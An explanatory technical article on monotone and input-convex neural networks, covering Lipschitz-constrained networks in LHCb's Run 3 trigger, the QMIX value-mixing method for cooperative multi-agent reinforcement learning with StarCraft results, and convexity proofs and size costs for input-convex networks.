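A network with both positive and negative weights can still be monotone by construction if the designer limits the size of the weights. The LHCb experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider has used such networks since 2022 to decide which proton collisions to record.

### Choosing which collisions to keep

Bunches of protons cross and collide visibly inside LHCb about 30 million times a second. The experiment can't store all the data, so software called the trigger selects events in two stages. The first stage runs on graphics processors and passes on about a million events a second. The second reconstructs each of those in full and keeps about 100,000. Delaney, Schulte and colleagues stress in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (2023) that discarded events are lost for good, so nobody can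 repair a bad selection afterwards.

Much of LHCb's research concerns particles that contain a beauty quark. These particles live for about 1.6 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and fly about a centimetre before they decay, so their decay products start away from the collision point. Because beauty particles are heavy, the products also tend to have high transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam). A network scores how closely a group of two or three tracks resembles such a decay, and the trigger keeps the event if the score exceeds a cut-off determined by the available storage.

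Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021) explain in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* why training alone gives the wrong behaviour here. In the simulated training data, extreme displacement and extreme momentum are more common in the background than in genuine decays. Some background tracks come from particles that hit detector material far from the collision. Others are false tracks that the software pieced together from unrelated signals, and these can appear to have very high momentum.

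An unconstrained network learned to reject the most displaced candidates, which maximised the number of genuine decays kept in the training sample because few known particles of this kind live longer than about 10 picoseconds. But the longest-lived particles are often the most interesting to physicists, and many proposed explanations of dark matter predict unknown particles that resemble beauty particles and live longer. Nobody can simulate every such particle in advance, so Kitouni and colleagues required the score to rise with displacement and momentum, including outside the range of the training data.

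### The construction

The construction starts from a network g that can't change quickly. For any two inputs x and y, and a limit λ that the designer chooses, g must satisfy

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ λ·(|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + …).

The sum in brackets is the 1-norm of the difference between x and y. Mathematicians call a function that obeys such a limit Lipschitz, and λ its Lipschitz constant. If only one input changes, the condition keeps the slope of g in that input between −λ and λ. The designer then picks the inputs in which the output should rise and adds them to g, multiplied by λ:

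f(x) = g(x) + λ·(sum of the chosen inputs).

If a chosen input rises by t and the others stay fixed, the added term rises by λt and g falls by at most λt, so f can't fall. Increasing an input that the designer did not choose can still raise or lower f.

To limit how much g can change, the designer limits the 1-norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest sum of absolute weights leaving any one of the layer's inputs. If a layer's inputs change by a total of c in absolute value, its weighted sums change by a total of at most c times the 1-norm. The biases don't affect this change. As long as the activation doesn't enlarge the total change, the network's output changes by at most the product of the 1-norms times the total change in its inputs. With m weight matrices, keeping each 1-norm at or below the m-th root of λ keeps this product at or below λ.

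Training adjusts unrestricted weights, and the network uses a copy rescaled to keep each matrix's 1-norm within a limit. With two matrices and λ = 4, for example, the limit is 2. If the weights leaving a unit are 3 and −1, their absolute values add up to 4, so the network uses 1.5 and −0.5. Weights already within the limit stay as they are. The bound holds throughout training because the network always uses the rescaled copy.

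### Why sorting replaces the ReLU

For f to be flat in a chosen input, g must have slope exactly −λ in that input, so the network has to be able to reach its slope limit, which is difficult with ReLU. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, cite a proof that a ReLU network whose layers obey this kind of limit with λ = 1 can't compute |x|. The usual formula, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), breaks the limit because the absolute values of its input weights, 1 and −1, add up to 2. Halving these weights gives |x|/2. Adding x then gives a function with slope 1/2 for negative x, where x + |x| would be flat.

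Nolte and colleagues use an activation called GroupSort instead. It divides a layer's weighted sums into groups of a fixed size and sorts each group in increasing order. Sorting moves the numbers without changing their values, so no part of the signal shrinks. It also never increases the total difference between two lists, so the bound on g still holds. A network can compute |x| with two units that hold x/2 and −x/2. Sorting turns them into −|x|/2 and |x|/2, and the output weights −1 and 1 give |x|. Both weight matrices have a 1-norm of 1.

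The same kind of small network can compute the maximum of two numbers, which ReLU networks with only non-negative weights can't. Take λ = 1 and two inputs, both chosen to be monotone. Two hidden units copy x₁ and x₂, GroupSort puts the smaller one first, and the output weights are −1 and 0. Then g(x) = −min(x₁, x₂), and

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − min(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂).

At (0.4, 0.2) the output is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Raising the second input to 0.3 gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, because the fall in g cancels the rise in the added term. Raising it to 0.9 gives 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9. If the output weights are 0 and −1 instead, f is the minimum of the two inputs, which isn't convex.

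### Why the 1-norm

The more familiar 2-norm, the square root of the sum of squares, would also keep every slope of g between −λ and λ, so f would still be monotone. But the 2-norm would limit the slopes jointly. With λ = 1 and two inputs, the squares of g's two slopes could add up to at most 1. If the two slopes were equal, neither could be below −1/√2, so both slopes of f would be at least 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. The network therefore couldn't represent a function that is level in both inputs, such as a constant.

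The problem gets worse with more monotone inputs. With seven, at least one slope of f would always be 0.62 or more. The 1-norm limits each slope of g separately, so f can have any combination of slopes between 0 and 2λ in its monotone inputs.

The network still can't represent functions steeper than 2λ. This limit matters less for decisions with two outcomes, because dividing a score and its cut-off by the same positive constant changes no decision. Kitouni and colleagues point out that the difficulty is in training, because standard objectives reward large scores that a bounded network can't produce. Nolte and colleagues trained networks that fit every training image in standard collections, even with random labels, but they adjusted the objective and used 100,000 passes through the data.

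Their monotone networks can also be very small. On COMPAS, one of the shared benchmarks, a network with 37 parameters reached 69.3% accuracy, while an ordinary network with 23,112 parameters, which a solver had certified as monotone, reached 68.8%.

GroupSort networks are universal approximators of functions that obey the Lipschitz condition under a slightly different weight limit, which caps each first-layer weight individually and, in later layers, the total absolute weight entering each unit. Nolte and colleagues had not proved this for the version described above, but they had found no function that it failed to approximate with enough layers.

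### The networks in the trigger

LHCb uses the construction in both stages of the trigger. In the first stage, a network by Kitouni and colleagues scores pairs of tracks from four inputs, with λ = 2. They compared it with a network of the same size that had neither the weight limits nor the added term. In a simplified problem with only momentum and displacement as inputs, the unconstrained network's efficiency, the share of genuine decays it kept, fell as the particle's lifetime grew. The monotone network's efficiency stayed nearly constant above a few picoseconds, but its average over all lifetimes was a few percent lower than the unconstrained network's.

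Kitouni and colleagues also tested decision trees with monotone constraints, which solved the lifetime problem too. But the trees' boundary between accepted and rejected candidates was jagged, so the efficiency changed abruptly at certain momenta, which makes it harder to measure how many particles occur at each momentum. The network's boundary was smooth, and on the trigger's graphics processors the network ran four times as fast as the decision trees that LHCb had planned to use.

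The second stage has one network for pairs of tracks and another for triples. Each has four hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 32 units, with about 5,000 parameters in total. The version that Delaney and colleagues describe treats the inputs of the pair network as follows.

| Input | Must the score rise with it? |
|---|---|
| Smaller transverse momentum of the two tracks | Yes |
| Sum of the tracks' transverse momenta | Yes |
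| Transverse momentum of the pair | Yes |
| Smaller displacement of the two tracks from the collision point | Yes |
| Larger displacement of the two tracks | No |
| Distance flown before the decay | No |
| Closest approach between the tracks | No |
| Mass, corrected for particles that escaped | No |
| Quality of the fit to a common decay point | No |

The displacements and the flight distance are measured relative to their uncertainties. The network for triples has 17 inputs and is monotone in seven of them. Delaney and colleagues call this a conservative choice, made to avoid unwanted biases in the selection.

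Before the inputs reach the network, the software takes logarithms of some of them and clips values to within five standard deviations of the mean. Neither operation can reverse the order of two values, so the guarantee also holds for the original quantities. However, the score stops rising once a quantity passes its clipping limit.

Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, tried a range of values for λ and chose 1.75 for pairs and 2.0 for triples. These were large enough to select genuine decays efficiently and small enough that errors within the detector's resolution couldn't change the score much. Their simulations suggest that the networks would still work well with less storage. For a type of beauty decay that was not in the training data, the trigger kept about 80% of the decays with high transverse momentum even when the output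 rate was cut to half its nominal value.

### The test on a decay left out of training

Delaney and colleagues compared the pair network with an unconstrained network of the same size on a simulated decay that neither had trained on, in which a beauty particle turns into a charm particle, a tau lepton and a neutrino. They set cut-offs so that each network kept 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of these decays overall, then looked at how the efficiency varied with the distance flown.

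The monotone network kept more of the highly displaced candidates than the unconstrained network and performed about as well on the others. The physicists wanted this behaviour for particles missing from the simulations, although the test used a known type of particle.

At the largest displacements, the monotone network's efficiency also dropped slightly. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only what happens when one chosen input rises and all the others stay fixed. In real decays, several inputs change together. The distance flown is an unconstrained input, and Delaney and colleagues explain that other unconstrained inputs can look much more like background at very large distances.

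Kitouni and colleagues had warned about an extreme version of this problem. Suppose the output must be monotone in both x₁ and x₂, but x₂ always equals −x₁ in the data. The function ½x₁ + 1.5x₂ rises with each input separately, but on the data it falls as x₁ rises, from −1 at (1, −1) to −2 at (2, −2). A proof about changing one input at a time cannot determine which way the output should go when both inputs change.

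### Rising with displacement but falling with lifetime

The same limitation has caused trouble in Run 3, the current data-taking period. Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026) report in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* that each crossing now produces 5.3 visible collisions on average, up from 1.1 in earlier runs. The software sometimes attaches a track from one collision to a decay from another, and the resulting candidate appears to have flown far and so to have lived a long time. Genuine decays and ordinary background both become exponentially rarer as lifetime increases, so these false combinations dominate at long lifetimes. Training can therefore push the network to penalise long-lived candidates.

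The network's inputs are related to lifetime but don't include it. Albrecht and colleagues state that the score should therefore rise approximately with lifetime, but that this can't be guaranteed. Physicists who study the timing of decays need a selection efficiency that doesn't depend on lifetime when the lifetime is long.

In simulations of one common beauty decay, efficiency fell by 2.5 percentage points for the pair network and 2.2 for the triple network with each picosecond of lifetime beyond 4 picoseconds. Albrecht and colleagues tried two training penalties that discourage a relationship between score and lifetime. The better one reduced the decline to 1.1 points for pairs and 0.7 for triples, though the uncertainty on the triple figure is almost as large as the figure itself. In their fits, the efficiency at 4 picoseconds was about the same with and without this penalty.

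LHCb has also relaxed some of the monotone constraints. The triple network's output had to be monotone in the sum of the tracks' transverse momenta and in the transverse momentum of the whole triple only for data taken from 2022 to 2024.

### What the weight limit does by itself

LHCb uses the weight limit without the added term in two other networks, which identify muons and electrons. These networks aren't monotone, but the limit on g still ensures that a small change in the measurements can't cause a large change in the score. (The added term weakens this protection, since the slope in a chosen input can reach 2λ.)

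Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, compared both networks with otherwise identical ones whose limits were so loose that they had no effect. On undistorted simulations, the constrained and unconstrained networks performed identically. To test robustness, they moved two of the muon detector's stations 20 millimetres in opposite directions in the simulation, far more than expected in practice. The constrained network still identified 83% of muons, against 75% for the unconstrained one, when both wrongly accepted the same share of other particles. When they made the electrons' energy deposits 30% wider, the corresponding figures for electrons were 81% and 76%.

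Small distortions barely affected either type of network, so the benefit appeared only under severe distortions. A tighter limit would have protected the networks more but made them less accurate on undistorted data. The networks have about 500 parameters each and take 0.7% and 0.6% of the first stage's computing time. They have been running stably in the trigger, but the published efficiencies come from simulations.

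### Results from data taking

The trigger's efficiency is hard to measure on real collisions because the trigger discards the events it rejects. *A framework and implementation for data-driven trigger efficiency estimation at LHCb* (Albrecht, Gooding and colleagues, 2025) describes how LHCb estimates it. Analysts take recorded events that the trigger would have kept because of some other particle, even without the decay of interest. They then count how often that decay alone would have been enough for the trigger to keep the event. If it would have been enough in 700 out of 1,000 such events, the estimated efficiency is 70%.

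The estimate assumes that the other particle and the decay are independent. They aren't quite independent, because beauty quarks usually appear in pairs, so analysts make a separate estimate for each narrow range of momentum and other quantities.

With this method, Albrecht, Gooding and colleagues (2024) found in *Data-driven efficiencies of the LHCb High-Level Trigger in Run 3* that the first stage was clearly more efficient in 2024 than the trigger used until 2018. The gains were most notable at low transverse momentum, for decays into hadrons (particles made of quarks) and into electrons. Albrecht and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of an earlier hardware stage, which had made a rough selection before any software ran. LHCb (2025) reported a first-stage gain of two to four times for decays into hadrons. LHCb (2024) also reported large gains for electrons and charm particles,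 but only a small one for muons.

vom Bruch (2025), in *The upgraded LHCb trigger system*, reported that both stages reached their expected performance in 2024 and surpassed the earlier trigger in many cases. In 2025 the first stage went far beyond its design goals.

These results compare whole trigger systems. LHCb replaced the tracking detectors, hardware stage and selection algorithms together, so the results can't show how much the monotone constraint contributed. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that the second-stage networks performed better than the decision trees they replaced, but that comparison doesn't isolate the constraint either. The closest test of the constraint is the simulated comparison with an unconstrained network of the same size.

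The efficiency measurements also cannot check the behaviour that motivated the design, because they need a decay that analysts can already recognise in the recorded data. For a long-lived particle that nobody has seen, physicists have only the simulations and the proof, and the proof covers changes in the chosen inputs only when everything else stays the same.

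## Team learning with a monotone mixing network (QMIX)

Physicists at LHCb used non-negative weights to make a score rise with certain measurements. QMIX, a method for training teams of software agents, uses them so that agents trained together can choose their actions separately and still make the best joint choice.

### Training together, acting alone

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and learns to estimate each action's value, the future reward it will bring. A trained agent takes the action with the highest value. In a cooperative team, all agents share one reward, so the team needs the value of the joint action, the combination of all the agents' choices. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, which is too many to compare at every step.

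*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) considers teams of agents that train in a simulator or laboratory, where the training software has access to everything. After training, each agent sees only its own surroundings and can't consult the others. If the agents learned independently, each would face an environment that changes as the others learn, and training might never settle. Learning a single value for the whole team avoids this problem but doesn't specify what each agent should do.

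QMIX combines the two approaches. Each agent i has its own network, which gives a value Qᵢ to each action the agent can take. During training, another function combines the values of the chosen actions into a team value, Q_tot. If every agent takes the action with its highest Qᵢ, the resulting joint action must have the highest Q_tot. Researchers call this requirement individual-global-max consistency.

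An earlier method, value-decomposition networks (VDN), adds the agents' values. A sum is largest when each term is largest, so VDN is consistent. However, few team values are sums. QMIX allows any function that never falls when one of the agents' values rises.

### The mixing network

The function that combines the values is a small neural network. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version with one hidden layer of 32 units. If Q is the list of the agents' values, it computes

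Q_tot = |v|·ELU(|W|·Q + b) + c,

where the bars take the absolute value of every weight. The ELU activation returns z when z is positive and e^z − 1 otherwise, so it always increases. The mixing network is therefore monotone by the layer-by-layer argument for non-negative weights.

The proof of consistency changes one agent's action at a time. In any joint action, replacing agent 1's action with the one that maximizes Q₁ doesn't lower Q₁ and leaves the other agents' values unchanged, so Q_tot doesn't fall. The same is true for agent 2, and so on. Once every agent has its highest-valued action, Q_tot is at least as high as it was at the start. Because the starting joint action was arbitrary, no joint action has a higher team value than the final one. For the ten agents above, finding the best joint action means comparing 100 individual values.

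Other joint actions can tie with this one. For example, if the weights on agent 2's value are all zero, Q_tot is the same whatever agent 2 does. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore states the requirement as an inclusion, meaning that the agents' separate choices must together be among the best joint actions.

QMIX makes the team value monotone in the agents' values, but not in what the agents observe. An agent's network has unrestricted weights, so Qᵢ can rise or fall as an enemy comes closer. The team value can depend on the full state of the environment in any way, because separate networks, called hypernetworks, read the state and output the weights and biases of the mixing network. The absolute value applies only to the mixing weights they output, so the hypernetworks' own weights can have any sign.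 If the state went into the mixing network alongside the agents' values, Q_tot could never fall as any part of the state increased. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network or the hypernetworks.

The proof guarantees that the agents' separate choices maximise Q_tot, but not that Q_tot is accurate, so the choices may maximise an estimate that ranks the joint actions wrongly.

### A game that fits and a game that doesn't

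In the two games below, two agents each choose A or B, and the team receives the payoff. Both games come from Rashid and colleagues, but the names are new.

| Joint action | Bonus game | Matching game |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 2 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| B and A | 1 | 1 |
| B and B | 8 | 8 |

In the bonus game, B is better for each agent whatever the other does. QMIX can represent the payoffs exactly with one hidden unit. Let both agents give A the value 0 and B the value ln 7, about 1.95, and let the mixing network compute

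Q_tot = (49/6)·ELU(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2 ln 7) + 8.

If both agents choose B, the ELU receives 0 and the result is 8. If only one does, the ELU receives −ln 7 and returns 1/7 − 1 = −6/7, so the result is 8 − 7 = 1. If neither does, the ELU returns 1/49 − 1 = −48/49 and the result is 0.

VDN can't represent the bonus game because it adds the agents' values, which forces the payoffs of (A, A) and (B, B) to have the same total as those of (A, B) and (B, A). The closest it can get is −1.5 for (A, A), 2.5 for (A, B) and (B, A), and 6.5 for (B, B). To show that such errors can change decisions, Rashid and colleagues added an earlier step in which agent 1 chooses between the bonus game and a game that always pays 7. VDN estimated the best outcome of the bonus game at 6.51, so it took the 7, while QMIX learned the correct values and earned 8.

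In the matching game, each agent's better action depends on the other's choice. No monotone mixing function of any size can represent this, because agent 1 must value one of its actions, A or B, at least as highly as the other, and monotonicity then makes that action at least as good whatever agent 2 chooses.

- If Q₁(A) ≥ Q₁(B), then when agent 2 plays B, the team value of (A, B) is at least that of (B, B), so 1 ≥ 8.
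- If Q₁(B) ≥ Q₁(A), then when agent 2 plays A, the team value of (B, A) is at least that of (A, A), so 1 ≥ 2.

Both are false. By the same argument, QMIX cannot exactly represent the payoffs of any game in which an agent strictly prefers one action when its partner makes one choice and a different action when its partner makes another. QMIX can still choose correctly in the matching game. The monotone table with the smallest squared error assigns 8 to (B, B) and 4/3 to the other three action pairs, so both agents pick B.

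### The convexity restriction

The ELU is convex as well as increasing, because its slope rises from 0 towards 1 and then stays at 1. With non-negative weights, the team value is therefore convex in the agents' values for any fixed state. Rashid and colleagues chose the ELU because a ReLU would turn negative sums into 0, leaving the agents with no gradient. But the mixing network is still convex with the ELU, so they are wrong to state that a wide enough one can approximate any monotone function.

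The restriction also excludes some simple games. Suppose two agents each have a button and the team earns 1 if at least one of them presses. Pressing never lowers the payoff, so the game is monotone. But the payoff is the maximum of two numbers, which ReLU networks with non-negative weights can't compute. The mixing network uses ELU, whose slope also never falls, so it has the same limit and is wrong by at least 1/4 on some joint action.

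The best fit gives 0.25 when nobody presses, 0.75 when one agent does and 1.25 when both do. Both agents still press, which is a correct choice, but the team value is too high. The training target for each state depends partly on the highest team value in the next state, so this error can spread to earlier decisions.

The restriction seems to have done little harm on StarCraft II, a combat game that Rashid and colleagues used for testing. When they replaced the ELU with tanh, an S-shaped activation that isn't convex, they saw at most small gains in learning speed for some runs. With the ELU, the mixing function that QMIX learned was close to linear at most time steps anyway.

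### Results on StarCraft

In these tests each agent controls one unit, such as a soldier, sees only its immediate surroundings, and fights an army run by the game's built-in software. In 2018, Rashid and colleagues compared methods on six battles with 20 training runs each. Independent learners never learned to win consistently. QMIX was the strongest method overall, and its lead was largest in battles with several types of unit. VDN matched it in a battle between two groups of eight identical soldiers.

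The 2020 article introduced a harder set of 14 battles, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. The table shows the median percentage of test battles won near the end of training on some of these 14. The scripted rule sends the whole team to attack the nearest enemy.

| Battle | Independent learning | VDN | QMIX | Scripted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same | 10 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
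| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 7 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 45 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings against the same | 99 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Over all 14 battles, these medians average 65% for QMIX, 53% for VDN and 31% for independent learning. QMIX wasn't the best method in every battle, and every method failed in three of them.

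Most of QMIX's lead over VDN on the battles tested came from something other than its ability to represent non-linear monotone functions. Rashid and colleagues removed the activation from the mixing network but kept both layers of weights, so that it could only compute weighted sums. This version performed almost as well as the full one. A mixing network with a single layer of weights, which can represent exactly the same sums, did worse on two of the three battles. They conclude that the extra layer mainly made training easier. Making the weights depend on the state also helped.

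### Wrong joint actions and Weighted QMIX

A monotone network that can't represent a game exactly must assign wrong values to some joint actions, possibly including the best one. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) studies this with a game in which two agents must both risk playing A.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
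| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

They treat QMIX as a search for the monotone table with the smallest total squared error, weighting every joint action equally. They say this table gives (A, A) a value of −12 and gets everything else right, so the agents settle for a payoff of 0. But that table doesn't have the smallest error. Its squared error is 20² = 400, whereas the monotone table with 8 for (A, A) and −6 everywhere else has an error of 8 × 6² = 288 and leads to the right choice.

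Their conclusion does hold if the top payoff is 6 instead of 8. For (A, A) to have the highest fitted value, both agents must value A most. The fitted value of (A, B) must then be at least that of (B, B), and the other −12 and 0 entries are constrained in the same way, so the best fit again gives all eight of them −6, with a squared error of 288. If both agents value A least, the five entries in A's row and column can all take their average, −8.4, and the zeros are fitted exactly. The squared error is then only 259.2, so the best fit ranks the best joint action among the worst.

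Training can also end with a poor fit when a better one exists. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained QMIX on the same game with a top payoff of 12. QMIX learned a value of −12 for (A, A) and about 0 for the four joint actions without A.

Weighted QMIX gives less weight to errors on joint actions that are unlikely to be the best. In the game with a top payoff of 6, suppose every squared error except the one on (A, A) is multiplied by 0.1. The table that ranks (A, A) highest then has a total error of 28.8. Any table in which an agent doesn't value A most must give one of the −12 entries a value at least as high as that of (A, A), and the errors on those two entries alone add up to at least 29.4. The best fit therefore leads the agents to choose (A, A).

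This works because, for any joint action, some monotone table ranks it highest, so the monotone constraint never excludes the best one. Rashid and colleagues prove that with a small enough weight on the other joint actions, the best-fitting monotone table always ranks the best joint action highest. The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state and that the fit is computed exactly.

In a real task nobody knows the best joint action in advance, so Weighted QMIX has two practical versions. One gives full weight whenever the current team value is below its training target, since an underestimated joint action might be the best one. The other approximates the rule in the example. Both also train a second, unconstrained network to estimate the value of joint actions. The training targets use this network's value for the joint action that the monotone network rates highest.

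In a hunting game with eight agents, the team lost 2 points whenever an agent tried to catch prey alone. QMIX never learned to earn a positive reward, while both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the game. They also performed better than QMIX on StarCraft when agents tried more random actions during training. Random actions hurt QMIX because they make the fit give more weight to poor joint actions. But in the battle of 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings, Weighted QMIX did worse than QMIX with extra exploration, and changing the design of the second network recovered much of the lost performance.

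### Relaxing or dropping the constraint

Other methods try to represent every team value that satisfies individual-global-max consistency, including values that aren't monotone in the agents' estimates.

- QTRAN learns an unrestricted team value alongside a VDN-style sum and uses training penalties to make the two agree on the best joint action. Exact agreement would be too expensive to compute, and Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN barely beat independent learning on fairly easy StarCraft battles.
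- QPLEX splits the team value into a part that depends only on the state and a part that compares actions, and requires monotonicity only in the second part. In theory it covers all consistent team values, but it failed the hunting game.
- SMIX(λ) changes the training target. Its designers said that it could represent more functions than QMIX, but it keeps the non-negative mixing weights, so Rashid and colleagues point out that it represents exactly the same ones.

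Hu and colleagues drop the constraint and let the mixing weights take any sign. They argue that training corrects itself as long as the agents mostly take the actions they currently value most. Their theorem covers settings of the network that fit every payoff exactly in a game with a single state. If the agents' separate choices are wrong at such a setting, the setting is supposed to be unstable, so that training moves away from it.

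The proof has a serious gap. Training minimises a weighted sum of squared errors, which is never negative and is zero at these settings, so each setting is a minimum and no small step can reduce the error. The proof also assumes that when the joint choice is wrong, some agent can improve the payoff by changing its action alone. But in the game above, an agent that switches from B to A alone lowers the payoff from 0 to −12.

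The experiments are better evidence. On the game with a top payoff of 12, the unconstrained network learned the whole table correctly, and both agents chose A. It also won more often than QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three hard StarCraft battles and outperformed them on three football tasks, with five runs for each. However, removing the constraint from QMIX with no other changes gave very poor results on one of the hard battles. The successful version also rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar states. Its training target uses the next joint action that the agents actually took, because without the constraint, maximising each agent's value separately may not find the highest team value. On two other StarCraft battles, this version learned more slowly than QMIX and ended at about the same level.

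Hu and colleagues note that consistency isn't guaranteed before training has converged. In QMIX it holds from the first training step.

The constraint remains in use in 2026. *SACHI* (2026) trains agents to exchange information through a graph network but still combines their values with QMIX's non-negative mixing network. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presents QMIX as the standard step beyond adding the agents' values. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), on teams of language models, lists QTRAN and QPLEX as ways to represent more team values. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* addresses how to keep training from settling on a poor joint action, which is still a research question.

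## Input-convex networks: the proof and the cost in depth and size

QMIX's mixing network must be monotone, and its convexity is a side effect that limits what it can represent. Other applications need convexity but not monotonicity. Brandon Amos, Lei Xu and Zico Kolter introduced the input-convex neural network (ICNN) for this purpose in 2017. It keeps the non-negative weights between hidden layers but lets the weights on the original inputs take either sign.

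### The architecture and the proof

Let x be the input and zᵢ the list of outputs of hidden layer i. The next layer computes

zᵢ₊₁ = g(Wᵢzᵢ + Vᵢx + bᵢ),

where g is the activation, Wᵢ holds the weights between the two hidden layers, Vᵢ holds weights that connect the input directly to the new layer, and bᵢ holds the biases. The first hidden layer has only the direct connections, and the output layer has no activation. Gammer (2026), in *Universal neural network approximation of symmetric polyconvex energies and envelopes*, restates the conditions of Amos, Xu and Kolter: every entry of every Wᵢ is non-negative, and g is convex and non-decreasing. The direct weights and the biases are free.

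A building's energy bill at outdoor temperature t could follow 2·ReLU(15 − t) + 3·ReLU(t − 20). It is lowest between 15 and 20 degrees and rises by 2 for each degree below that range and by 3 for each degree above it. The first unit has the weight −1 on t, which an ICNN allows because t is an original input. The weights 2 and 3 act on hidden units, so they must be non-negative.

The proof of convexity goes layer by layer. Suppose every unit in layer i is a convex function of x. A unit in the next layer first forms a sum s(x), which adds non-negative multiples of these convex functions to a linear function of x and a constant. Multiplying the convexity inequality by a non-negative number preserves it, and so does adding two such inequalities, so s is convex. For any two inputs x and y and any t between 0 and 1,

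g(s(t·x + (1 − t)·y)) ≤ g(t·s(x) + (1 − t)·s(y)) ≤ t·g(s(x)) + (1 − t)·g(s(y)).

The left inequality holds because s is convex and g never decreases, and the right one holds because g is convex. So the unit's output is convex. The induction starts at the first hidden layer, where the sums are linear functions plus constants and therefore convex. The output layer takes one more sum like those in the hidden layers, so its result is convex too.

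A negative weight between hidden layers would break the proof, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The direct weights can have any sign because a linear function satisfies the convexity inequality with equality, and so does its negative.

### Why the input feeds every layer

An unconstrained ReLU network can pass a number x through a hidden layer without changing it. Two units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer subtracts the second from the first to recover x. An ICNN can't do this, because the subtraction needs a negative weight on a hidden unit.

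Without direct connections, a ReLU network with non-negative weights after its first layer could not compute f(x) = x on the whole number line. Its output would be a constant plus non-negative multiples of ReLU outputs, so it could never fall below that constant. On a bounded region, a unit with a large bias c can store x + c, which stays positive, and a later bias can subtract c. But each linear function carried this way takes up a unit in every layer it crosses.

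With direct connections, two hidden layers of one unit each compute the maximum of three numbers:

max(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₃ + ReLU(x₂ − x₃ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)).

At (5, 2, 4) the inner unit returns 3, the outer unit returns 2 − 4 + 3 = 1, and the output is 4 + 1 = 5, the maximum. All the negative weights act on original inputs, and the one weight between the hidden units is 1. The negative weights are necessary because a network with only non-negative weights cannot compute or closely approximate even the maximum of two numbers. Each further number adds a hidden layer with a single unit, which compares the running maximum with the new number.

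### Approximating any convex function

This chain leads to a proof that ICNNs can approximate every continuous convex function on a bounded region. A smooth convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes. The maximum of many tangent planes is therefore a convex function made of flat pieces that never exceeds the smooth function, and it gets closer to that function as the points of contact get denser. The chain computes this maximum when the tangent planes, which are linear functions plus constants, replace the numbers x₁, x₂, …. It can compute every convex piecewise linear function exactly in the same way.

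The construction needs one unit per layer and one layer per affine piece, counting the output layer. Gagneux et al. credit it to Chen et al. and describe it as far from what anyone would use in practice.

The chain can be far larger than necessary, for example when approximating the sum of the squares of ten inputs between 0 and 1. The gap between x² and its tangent at t is (x − t)², so the maximum of the tangents at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 stays within 0.01 of x² on this interval. Adding these maxima over the ten inputs approximates the sum of squares to within 0.1. The resulting function has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 linear pieces, so the chain would have 9,765,624 hidden layers. A single hidden layer of 40 units, one for each of the four bends per input, computes exactly the same function.

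Gammer works out how many flat pieces a single hidden layer can produce. With two inputs, each ReLU unit bends the function along a straight line, and N lines divide the plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. Ten units therefore give at most 56 pieces, compared with the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 implied by an earlier published count. That count is too high because each unit is on on one side of its line and off on the other, so most combinations of on and off never occur.

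Adding units to a single hidden layer is not always enough, even for approximation. An unconstrained network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but an ICNN with one hidden layer cannot closely approximate the maximum of three numbers. Popoviciu's inequality, from 1965, shows why. For any convex function φ of one number and any numbers a, b and c,

φ(a) + φ(b) + φ(c) + 3φ((a + b + c)/3) ≥ 2φ((a + b)/2) + 2φ((b + c)/2) + 2φ((c + a)/2).

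Each hidden unit is a convex function of its weighted sum. Adding non-negative multiples of the units and a linear function preserves the convexity inequality, so the whole network satisfies it for any two inputs and any point between them.

The maximum is 1 at each of the points (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), 1 at the midpoint of each pair, and 2/3 at their centre. The left side is then 3 + 2 = 5 and the right side is 6, so the maximum violates the inequality by 1. The coefficients add up to 12, so an ICNN with one hidden layer must have an error of at least 1/12 at one of these seven points, however many units it has.

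### One hidden layer

Gagneux and colleagues prove that if an unconstrained ReLU network with one hidden layer is convex, an ICNN of the same shape computes the same function, so the constraint requires no extra depth or width in this case.

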